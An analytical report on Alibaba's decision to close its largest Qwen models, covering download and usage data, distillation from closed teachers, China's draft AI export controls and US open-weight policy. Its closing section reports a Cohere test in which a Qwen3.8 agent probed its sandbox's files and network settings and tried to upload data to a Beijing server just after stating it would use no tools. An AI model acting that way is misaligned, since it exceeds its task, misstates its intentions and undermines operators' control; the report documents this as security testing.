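Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release, and C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest number that any model in size class b had at the same age. A score of 1 puts a model level with tenth place in its class. They calculated these scores for the Qwen3.5 models that Alibaba opened in February and early March:

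| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.97 | 8.93 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10.44 | 12.13 | 8.01 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 7.38 | 4.92 | 7.27 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.22 | 10.72 | 10.10 |

After 30 days, the 397B model had the highest score of the four, more than twice that of the 4B. The score compares each model with the tenth-place model in its size class, which is easier to beat when the class has few models, so demand for the 397B was not necessarily twice as strong. But many people who could run a model of that size wanted this one, and two weeks later Alibaba closed its successor.

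Developers who wanted large open models had alternatives. GLM-5, Zhipu's open flagship, scored 20.21 at 30 days. At 90 days, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 9.55 and the 397B Qwen scored 5.85. Alibaba had closed the models that outside developers could most easily replace. This supports the claim that the ecosystem lost little, though not because everyone was content with small models.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many models, records how much text each model processes, so a single copy of a large model run by a hosting company counts in proportion to how much customers use it. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand the totals for the ten most used open models in each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of the tokens, down from 75.6 per cent in June 2025. Xiaomi, the phone maker, had 27.2 per cent, almost all of it from a 309B model released in December.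 Qwen did not lead, although it had more than twice the downloads of eight major rivals combined.

This is partly because a family whose use is spread over many models can miss the monthly top ten. People who run a small Qwen on a laptop also don't need a marketplace. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users are a narrow group and it favours models that are hard to get by API elsewhere. It is still a useful check on download counts, because it suggests that large open models account for a large share of use despite a tiny share of downloads.

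Developers also adapt large open models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100B parameters that American organisations published between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Many were compressed or converted to run on particular chips, especially by AMD. This is less ambitious than building a new product, but it lets large models run on machines that otherwise couldn't handle them, and nobody outside Alibaba can do it for Qwen3.7-Max.

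### Qwen's use after April

Builders as a whole do not appear to have left Qwen when Alibaba closed its larger models. Developers published about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day on Hugging Face throughout the first seven months of 2026, both in the three months before the closings began and in the four months after. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that adoption "is not driven only by individual launches". The total number of Qwen derivatives had reached 151,448 by the summer report, 4.7 times Llama's total.

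The autumn report puts the total at over 170,000, according to 凤凰网. If the earlier count dates from the end of July and the later one from about 20 November, as some of the report's other figures do, developers added at least 166 a day. "Over 170,000" is rounded, so the true rate could easily be as high as before.

Downloads also held up. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) cites the summer report's 2026 Hugging Face figures of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The 3 billion in the headline of Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) comes from a count that also includes other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate by comparing any of these totals with Lambert and Brand's 942.1 million.

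The most popular release of the period was a small model, Qwen3.8-27B. It received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded, and nearly 19,000 within three months. Likes are a poor guide to use, since only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in the summer report. But developers had good reason to be enthusiastic. In August the 27B model scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's closed flagship from May. Developers could download the better model less than three months after the closed one came out, and run it on one chip.

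American companies have begun to compete for the same users. Meta and Nvidia both released open models of about 30B parameters in August. By the end of November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had reached 2.1 million downloads within two weeks of its release, by Lambert and Brand's count.

OpenRouter's more recent figures are less informative about Qwen. According to 凤凰网, the newest DeepSeek and GLM models together handled about a fifth of requests that apparently came from AI agents. Both families were already strong among large open models, so their share could reflect users leaving Qwen or the position they held before April.

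The totals would be slow to show a loss, because developers can keep publishing Qwen derivatives for a long time without a new model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was still Alibaba's most downloaded model in its size class twenty months after its release. The totals also might not show it if a small group of developers moved from the 397B model to Kimi or DeepSeek. The test was also short, because Alibaba opened a flagship again in August. Despite these limits, the evidence favours the view that most builders did not need the models Alibaba closed.

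### Small models with closed teachers

Much of a good small model's quality may still come from a large one. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in May 2025, the two strongest Qwen3 models, the 235B and the dense 32B, went through four stages of training after they had learned to predict text. The main stages used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. The smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B and a 30B mixture of experts, skipped most of this and learned from the two large ones by distillation.

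The distillation had two steps. In the first, called off-policy, the large model (the teacher) wrote answers and the small model (the student) learned to imitate them. In the second, called on-policy, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. This corrected the student's own mistakes token by token, whereas reinforcement learning would mainly have given it feedback on whether the final answer was right.

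The team compared the methods on the 8B model, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. After the first step, the model scored 55.0 on the 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning from that point raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours.

An outside developer can copy the first step with any model that answers questions through an API, if the provider's terms allow it. The second step needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student has written, which in practice requires the teacher's weights. With a closed teacher, the developer would have to stop at about 55.0 or spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning to reach 67.6. These results cover one model on one kind of problem, and the size of the gap will vary. But they show that closing a flagship can hold back developers who never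 intended to run it for customers.

In 2025 Alibaba had published the weights of both teacher models, so a university lab could download Qwen3-32B and distil it into a model for Swahili or tax law. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the same way, the teacher may have been Qwen3.6-Plus or the Max preview, and nobody outside the company could have repeated the distillation. The same would be true of Qwen4-35B-A3B if its teacher was Qwen4-Max.

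This dependence does not make the published models worse. Qwen4-35B-A3B leads models of its size even though Qwen4-Max is closed. Distillation also makes it cheap for Alibaba to keep publishing small models, since each one needs little extra training once the flagship exists. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the on-policy step for the 8B model would have cost $3,600, not counting the far more expensive early training. But with the flagship closed, builders would have a harder time making good replacements if Alibaba stopped releasing small models or kept skipping the sizes below 10B.

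Developers could use another lab's open flagship as the teacher, but this is awkward because each model family divides text into tokens differently. A developer can't directly compare Kimi's token probabilities with those of a Qwen student, for example. The open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a more natural teacher for small Qwen models, some of which probably share its vocabulary. It takes at least two servers to run, but a lab would need them only while training the student.

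## Whether Beijing will let the strongest weights leave China

A lab can publish a flagship only if its government doesn't stop it. Most people who explain Alibaba's decisions, whether they stress money or competition, assume that the company itself chooses whether to release weights. Forecasts differ most on whether the company will keep that choice, because in the summer of 2026 Chinese officials began to discuss limits on what leaves the country.

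The April closings came before the first reported talks and may have had more to do with an argument inside Alibaba. According to Chinese press reports from January, the technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang (2026) mention the argument in a note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington.

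### The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

In early July, three unnamed people told Reuters that officials had spent the past month talking with the companies that make China's most advanced models about limiting foreign access to those models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Commerce Ministry, which oversees export rules, led the meetings, and the state planning agency also sent officials. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) attended.

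Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. It was unclear whether or when any of this would take effect. On 21 July the Financial Times reported similar consultations that also involved chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

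Two of the sources also said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Anthropic announced the model in April, and it can find and exploit software flaws by itself. This worry explains why Beijing would want a similar model, and perhaps why it would not want to release its weights.

Reuters also described a three-tier system of control, proposed by legal scholars, not by the officials at the meetings. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed it in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. As Cheung and Wang summarise it, developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file a notice. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only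 within a tightly controlled group.

Little is known about the companies' side of the talks, and none of the three answered Reuters' questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* quotes no company but reports the account of Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the rules that followed. They said that the published draft reflected many concerns that companies had raised, and that some of the AI entries had changed over several months to keep up with the industry. The article does not list the concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, so it has an interest in showing that the industry was heard.

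Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) said that month that nothing had been decided and open Chinese models were not about to vanish, but sensibly advised developers to stop taking future releases for granted. The talks did not prevent the next large release. Alibaba, which had taken part in them, published the 2.4-trillion-parameter weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August.

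### Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July

Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (translation from Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Some observers took this line as a decision in favour of open weights.

Webster thinks they read too much into Xi's speech. The second of its four views on AI called for greater awareness of risk and for secure, controllable AI, and Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates back to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed. Chinese policy documents also regularly pair development with security, and the country's main regulation on generative AI puts "equal emphasis" on the two.

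Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, similarly reads the speech as a continued commitment to open source, but under tighter control. The Wire China (2026) goes a little further and suggests that limits "may now be necessary". The speech gave labs with finished models very little guidance, because Xi did not say which capabilities would make a model's weights too dangerous to publish.

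Xi did have a diplomatic reason to keep weights available. At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai and meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. China would find it awkward to promise these countries AI and then stop them from downloading its models.

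### What the ministries proposed on 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The official text is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

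The announcement opened a draft of the new catalogue for comment until 15 November. It also required companies, from that day, to register exports of the listed technologies until the final catalogue takes effect. The licensing rules are still a proposal, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by 5 December.

Across all three fields, the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26. The proposed AI bans include tools that write and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists bans on the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive state data, and on AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted technologies include AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

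For general-purpose models, Yuyuan Tantian lists thresholds that include more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten. It does not say whether a model must meet one or several. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) says simply that the draft restricts models above 2 trillion parameters.

If size alone is enough, the parameter threshold currently matters far more than the training threshold. The training threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so Qwen3.8-Max would reach it only after about 175 trillion tokens. But with 2.4 trillion total parameters, it is over the parameter threshold, as is Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. The 397B Qwen3.5 and the small Qwen models that most people download are far below it. A lab could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under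 the threshold, though the model might still be covered because of its rank.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, according to its published answers to reporters. The table applies those answers to a model in the restricted class.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
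| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Not an export of the model |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the rules |
| Weights newly published as open source | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Model deployed on the lab's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Model deployed on another company's servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |

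API access passes the test if the model runs on a server in China, because the weights stay there. A customer in Berlin sends text to the server and gets back only the answer. If the server is in Singapore, the weights have left China, and the lab seems to need a licence to put them there, although it could get an automatic one if it runs the cloud itself.

This makes sense as a way to keep control of a technology, but it is less convincing as protection against misuse, the ministry's first reason for controlling AI. A foreign customer can also use a hosted model to write malicious code, though the lab can filter requests and watch for abuse. The exemption for devices is also hard to reconcile with the test, since a model on a phone has been moved there. The ministry presumably has small, cut-down versions in mind.

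Open-source releases would still need a licence, but it would be automatic, and the ministry says they could in effect go ahead as soon as the company files. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the same explanation that evening. The ministry also promised further help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the new Shanghai organisation.

A lab that wants to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's own servers would have to apply for an ordinary licence, and could be refused, unless the weights are already public. The draft is therefore stricter about handing weights privately to one foreign company than about publishing them for everyone. Officials may have wanted to avoid damaging an open-source industry that Xi had praised in July, since this difference would be odd if their aim were to keep technology in China.

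### How registration works

The company that owns the technology decides for itself whether an export involves a listed technology. If it does, the company registers on the Commerce Ministry's website before exporting. This process also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

The announcement requires registration in four situations: selling ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, a change that puts its owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry names in a notice. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology's intended use and the value of the deal. The announcement does not mention an approval or a waiting period. On paper, exporters only have to inform the government, and the ministry says the purpose is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks.

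The form was evidently not designed for open-weight releases, which have no particular recipient or destination and usually no price. Such releases are also not among the four situations. They come closest to the second, because a lab that publishes a model licenses it to anyone in the world.

On 22 October, six days after the rule began, the account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can carry on with their commercial work "as usual".

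The news was less of a change than it sounded, because people abroad were using DeepSeek long before, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. This was therefore not a first permission to operate overseas. Yuyuan Tantian does not name the models, and the two companies went through registration, the lighter procedure. The licences are still untested because they won't exist until the catalogue is final. The case does show that the ministry was not using registration to hold up every release. Other labs also kept publishing, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 became public around the same time.

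### What might make Beijing stop a release

The Chinese government could block the release of a model's weights, so Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but the Commerce Ministry was still consulting companies when Moonshot published K3, and a government that is still undecided may allow a release without having judged it safe.

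Beijing benefits considerably when Chinese labs publish their weights. Cheung and Wang stress China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Published weights let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models on their own machines, and let Chinese chipmakers tune their processors to run those models. They also let Chinese ministries, banks and the army run a model offline on classified data, with no supplier able to switch it off.

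That last benefit is a reason for Chinese institutions, but not anyone abroad, to have the weights. Beijing could in theory ask labs to supply the weights at home and keep them off Hugging Face, although weights held by thousands of Chinese companies would probably leak abroad before long.

Webster considers two risks that might outweigh the benefits. One is that dissidents would use open models against the Communist Party. Webster thinks this is unlikely to worry officials much, because people in China have to identify themselves to get online, the authorities watch the large platforms, and the models are trained with some political discipline. The other risk is cyberattacks on Chinese interests, which Webster thinks could well change minds in Beijing but have not done so yet. In a joint assessment, the American and British governments rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind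 in offensive cyber skills.

People who expect a crackdown mostly have this second risk in mind. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide they are "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026). The releases of July and August do not refute this forecast, because none of those models matched Mythos in these risks. Some Chinese scholars want written rules on which models are too dangerous to release. Huang Li proposes a list of models that labs may not publish, including any whose weights would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

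A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang there was reason for calm, because most people lack the computers to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the one country that has them, the United States, already has better models. The point about the United States is persuasive, but the point about computers is weaker than it sounds. At four bits per weight, Qwen3.8-Max fits on two servers, which a criminal group could rent. The group could not serve millions of users that way, but it might not need that capacity to look for flaws in a power company's software.

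Cheung and Wang predicted in August that Beijing would settle on tiers, and the October draft bears them out to a large extent. It bans some technologies, restricts others and leaves most alone. It is milder than Chen's proposal in one important respect, however:

| | Chen Bing's proposal, May | Ministries' draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Basic open models | File a notice | No control |
| Frontier open models | Export controls and security assessment | Automatic licence |
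| Most sensitive technology | Closed in principle, or opened within strict limits | Export banned |

For flagship models, which are in the middle row, Chen wanted a security assessment before release, while the ministries propose little more than paperwork. The comparison is rough because the two schemes don't divide models in exactly the same way.

Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), fits the draft best. It argues that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. Once labs have to apply for a licence, even an automatic one, officials can start refusing applications or take a technology off the automatic list without creating a new system. The draft is also consistent with Webster's view that Beijing has yet to decide the balance. The ministries have chosen to use licensing but, for now,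 have kept the restrictions light. ChinaTalk's doubt that Beijing would pay for open flagships is a separate matter, because Beijing could easily allow their release without funding them.

### How the rules could favour closing

Under the draft, newly publishing a restricted model's weights requires a licence, but hosting a model does not, as long as its weights stay in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches transfers of the technology more closely. A closed lab also avoids any burden the rules add to publishing weights.

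The effect of a licence requirement depends on how long approval takes and how likely refusal is. As an invented example, suppose a lab expects to gain $100,000 a day by publishing a flagship's weights rather than keeping them closed, and will replace the model after 100 days. If the licence takes two days, the lab still gains $9.8 million, less the cost of some paperwork, and publishes. Now suppose officials require a security review that takes 60 days, costs the lab $4 million to prepare and ends in refusal one time in four. Publishing for the remaining 40 days would gain the lab $4 million, so the expected gain is three quarters of that, or $3 million, which is less than the review costs. The lab therefore keeps the weights closed and sells API access, which it can do from the first day, even though officials never banned publication.

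Under the October terms, the effect should be small. Moonshot waited about twelve days after launching each of its last two flagships to publish the weights, so a quick filing would fit within a delay it already accepts. Uncertainty about which models are covered may matter more than the filing itself. Companies have to judge this for themselves, and lawyers who worked on the draft are still hoping for clearer guidance. A lab cannot take back weights it publishes by mistake, so a cautious legal department might prefer to offer the model only through an API, which avoids that risk.

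For some labs, though, the draft creates a reason to publish weights. The revenue-sharing deals that Zhipu explored with overseas hosts would involve moving private weights to another company's servers. If those models were in the restricted class, Zhipu would need an ordinary licence for each deal. It could instead get an automatic licence by publishing the weights, and the technology would then be public and outside the rules. Alibaba is less likely to need foreign hosts because it has its own cloud, and it could serve customers abroad under the lighter terms.

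The ministry's answers do not define open source, so models released on restrictive terms might not qualify for the automatic licence. Alibaba's August licence, for example, lets anyone download the 2.4T model but requires large hosting businesses to get permission. Many programmers would not call that open source, and officials might agree with them.

### Whether the rules explain Qwen4-Max

No official text or press report on the export proposal links it to Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. The ministries don't name any company or model. Yuyuan Tantian, which was keen to show that releases were continuing, doesn't mention Alibaba or Qwen. Alibaba launched the model the day after the comment period ended, but the timing alone is not evidence that the proposal caused the decision.

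Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is over the size threshold, so Alibaba would probably have had to register before publishing it. Moonshot was in the same position with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained K3 and so presumably just as large, and Moonshot had the weights on Hugging Face by 5 November. The rules therefore did not make it impossible to publish a flagship that autumn. They may have made Alibaba more hesitant, but only Alibaba or the ministry could confirm that. Alibaba had also withheld Max models in 2025 and again in April and May 2026, before the registration requirement existed.

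## What the closing means for United States policy on open weights

The United States government cannot make Alibaba publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, but it can help American companies publish their own models, limit who uses Chinese ones, or try to keep the most capable weights private everywhere. Supporters of each policy can cite Alibaba's closings as evidence. The closings were seldom the main reason for what people proposed, though, because much of the debate took place either before April 2026 or in the summer of that year, when Chinese labs were publishing flagships again.

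### Paying for an American alternative

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) has called since August 2025 for at least one American lab that trains open models on 10,000 or more of the newest GPUs. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the *ATOM Report* on downloads, started the project. The worry then was that China was publishing too much. If the best open models came from China, researchers and start-ups everywhere would build on them, and American labs would lose influence over the field.

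The White House had taken a similar position a month earlier in *America's AI Action Plan*, which argued that open models could become global standards in business and academic research. Its modest recommendations were to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get and to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It left each developer to decide whether to publish weights and did not propose a government-funded flagship model.

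Alibaba's closings add an argument about reliability. An American start-up that builds on Qwen gets a better base model only when Alibaba chooses to publish one, and in April Alibaba withheld the successor to its 397B model. That is a good reason to want a second supplier, but the supplier need not be American. OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed, so they too could withhold a model the start-up was counting on. The start-up needs a supplier that has promised to keep publishing, and a government could secure that promise by making publication a condition of funding.

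The cost is not prohibitive. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, running 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $175 million, a little less than the Takshashila Institution's estimate for training one leading open model. Keeping up would be harder, because Alibaba has been replacing its Max models every few months, and a lab that published one flagship a year would be behind for most of the year. The lab could save money by training one large model and then improving it, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro in about three months.

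Public funding also makes more sense if companies won't supply such models unpaid. Alibaba's record is some evidence that they won't. It earns money from renting out computers, so it has more reason than most companies to give models away, but it still withheld most of its flagships.

In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Its recommendations begin with a section called "Build the American Alternative".

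### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July, 32 technology companies and industry organisations published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Cisco, Dell, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Palantir and Y Combinator among the signers. OpenAI joined after the first version, which had 25 signers and also lacked Anthropic and Google, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026).

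The letter's signers made the usual case for open weights, including control over data, lower costs and less dependence on one provider. They also argued that open weights increase competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as AI labs. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but still asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which they said would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (quoted in Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

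The letter mainly responded to the threat of restrictions. It came eight days after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and shortly before Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, when more large open models were becoming available. Its point about depending on one provider applies only partly to Alibaba, because companies that build on Qwen still need Alibaba for the next version.

Many of the signers would profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. These companies have a commercial reason to pay for open models themselves, which weakens the case for public funding. But Alibaba has the same kind of reason and still closed its flagships.

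### Whether other open models could replace Qwen

Good substitutes for open Chinese models would make restrictions on those models less harmful and an American public lab less urgent. The table matches open Qwen models with American and European ones that need roughly similar hardware.

| Hardware | Open Qwen models | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 9B | Gemma 3, 1B to 12B |
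| One 80 GB chip | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4-35B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
| One or two servers | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Mistral Large 4 |

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0. The smaller has 21 billion parameters (3.6 billion active) and the larger has 117 billion (5.1 billion active). The larger fits on a single chip because OpenAI stored most of its weights at about four bits each. Both ranked above every Qwen model in their size classes in Lambert and Brand's download lists, so many developers had chosen American models of these sizes before anyone restricted the Chinese ones.

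Qwen4-35B-A3B is ahead of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on quality, as measured by Artificial Analysis's current index. Part of the gap is due to age, since gpt-oss was sixteen months old when the Qwen model came out and Gemma 3 dates from March 2025.

Google's Gemma matters most among small models, because Alibaba has not announced an open general-purpose model below 10 billion parameters since March. Developers can also try Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines.

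Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, the two best open models on the index in August, were both Chinese. Two newer models may have narrowed that lead. One is Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights the French company Mistral released in late October, according to The Next Web. At four bits, its weights take up about 500 GB and fit on one server with eight 80 GB chips, while Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, needs two such servers.

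Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. The open 2.4T Qwen is about 18 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE 1.1. Ergo and Qwen can't be ranked from different tests, but both trail Claude by about 20 points, which suggests that Ergo is not hopelessly behind the best open Qwen.

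Some of the substitutes have less restrictive licences. A hosting company can serve gpt-oss without asking OpenAI, but it needs Alibaba's permission to offer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next commercially. The insurer in the earlier example could also run gpt-oss-120b on one of its eight chips.

The House committee's finding therefore seems fair for large models and too pessimistic for mid-sized ones. Most companies could replace a mid-sized Qwen with an American model, though they would lose some quality. A company that wants the strongest open weights would probably still choose a Chinese model.

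### Limiting the use of Chinese models

In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment was a threat, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The Homeland Security Committee describes open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that "the monetization phase has begun".

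Alibaba's closings look more like decisions made model by model than the phased plan the report describes. Alibaba used to give models away and now charges for its best ones, which fits such a plan, but its Max models were closed from the start, and it opened one in August before closing the next. The report also says that state capital backs the strategy, while ChinaTalk found little state funding for labs.

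Even if the plan exists, charging for a model is not a security threat. The argument for limits holds only if Beijing could also use American dependence on Qwen to cause harm. The comparison with Huawei is weakest for models that people have already downloaded, because they don't need the developer's spare parts and software updates as a telephone network does. It fits the hosted Qwen4-Max better.

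Governments in the United States have mostly restricted DeepSeek:

| Who acted | When | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, New York and Virginia | By February 2025 | DeepSeek in state government |
| Commerce Department | March 2025 | DeepSeek's apps and websites on staff devices |
| Congress | December 2025 | DeepSeek in national security systems used for intelligence |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | July 2026 | DeepSeek's products, and others built on them, in civilian agencies |

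Virginia's order also bans DeepSeek from state wireless networks, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills covering other Chinese models on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). These rules apply to government devices and networks and don't stop a private American company from running Qwen.

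The DHS order goes furthest. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, unless the government's cybersecurity agency grants an exception. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. The order is dated 24 July, but DHS didn't publish the notice until 20 October, so a deadline counted from July would have passed before the notice appeared.

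DHS mainly objects to DeepSeek's hosted service. Its servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to company systems, and users may type sensitive information into it. The objection is now more relevant to Qwen, because Alibaba offers its newest flagship only as a hosted service. The objection supports limits on hosted Chinese services for sensitive work, but not a ban on downloaded weights.

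The DHS order also covers some of those, because it includes third-party products developed using DeepSeek. DHS gives a separate reason, that the models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws. That concern does not depend on whether Alibaba closes its flagship.

Political pressure for limits grew while Chinese labs were opening models. At the end of July a senior Republican senator asked the Trump administration for a coordinated strategy because American companies were relying more on Chinese AI, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights a few days earlier. If Chinese labs closed all their strongest models, Washington would have less reason to worry about downloads of powerful models and more reason to worry about traffic to Chinese servers.

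### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

The Canadian company Cohere gave supporters of limits some technical evidence in October. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere was running the model as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The task, from a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work, was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads.

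In a test by Cohere, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). It then tried to send a short test string to a storage bucket in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The sandbox blocked the upload. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) points out that the string did not include the file list or the network settings.

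Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere repeated the prompt. But a service handling ten million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the start of its own reasoning and an unfinished command, then collected hundreds of continuations. Between 23 and 36 per cent of them included the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent. These figures describe how the model finishes a network command that someone else has begun, so they don't estimate how often it would begin one.

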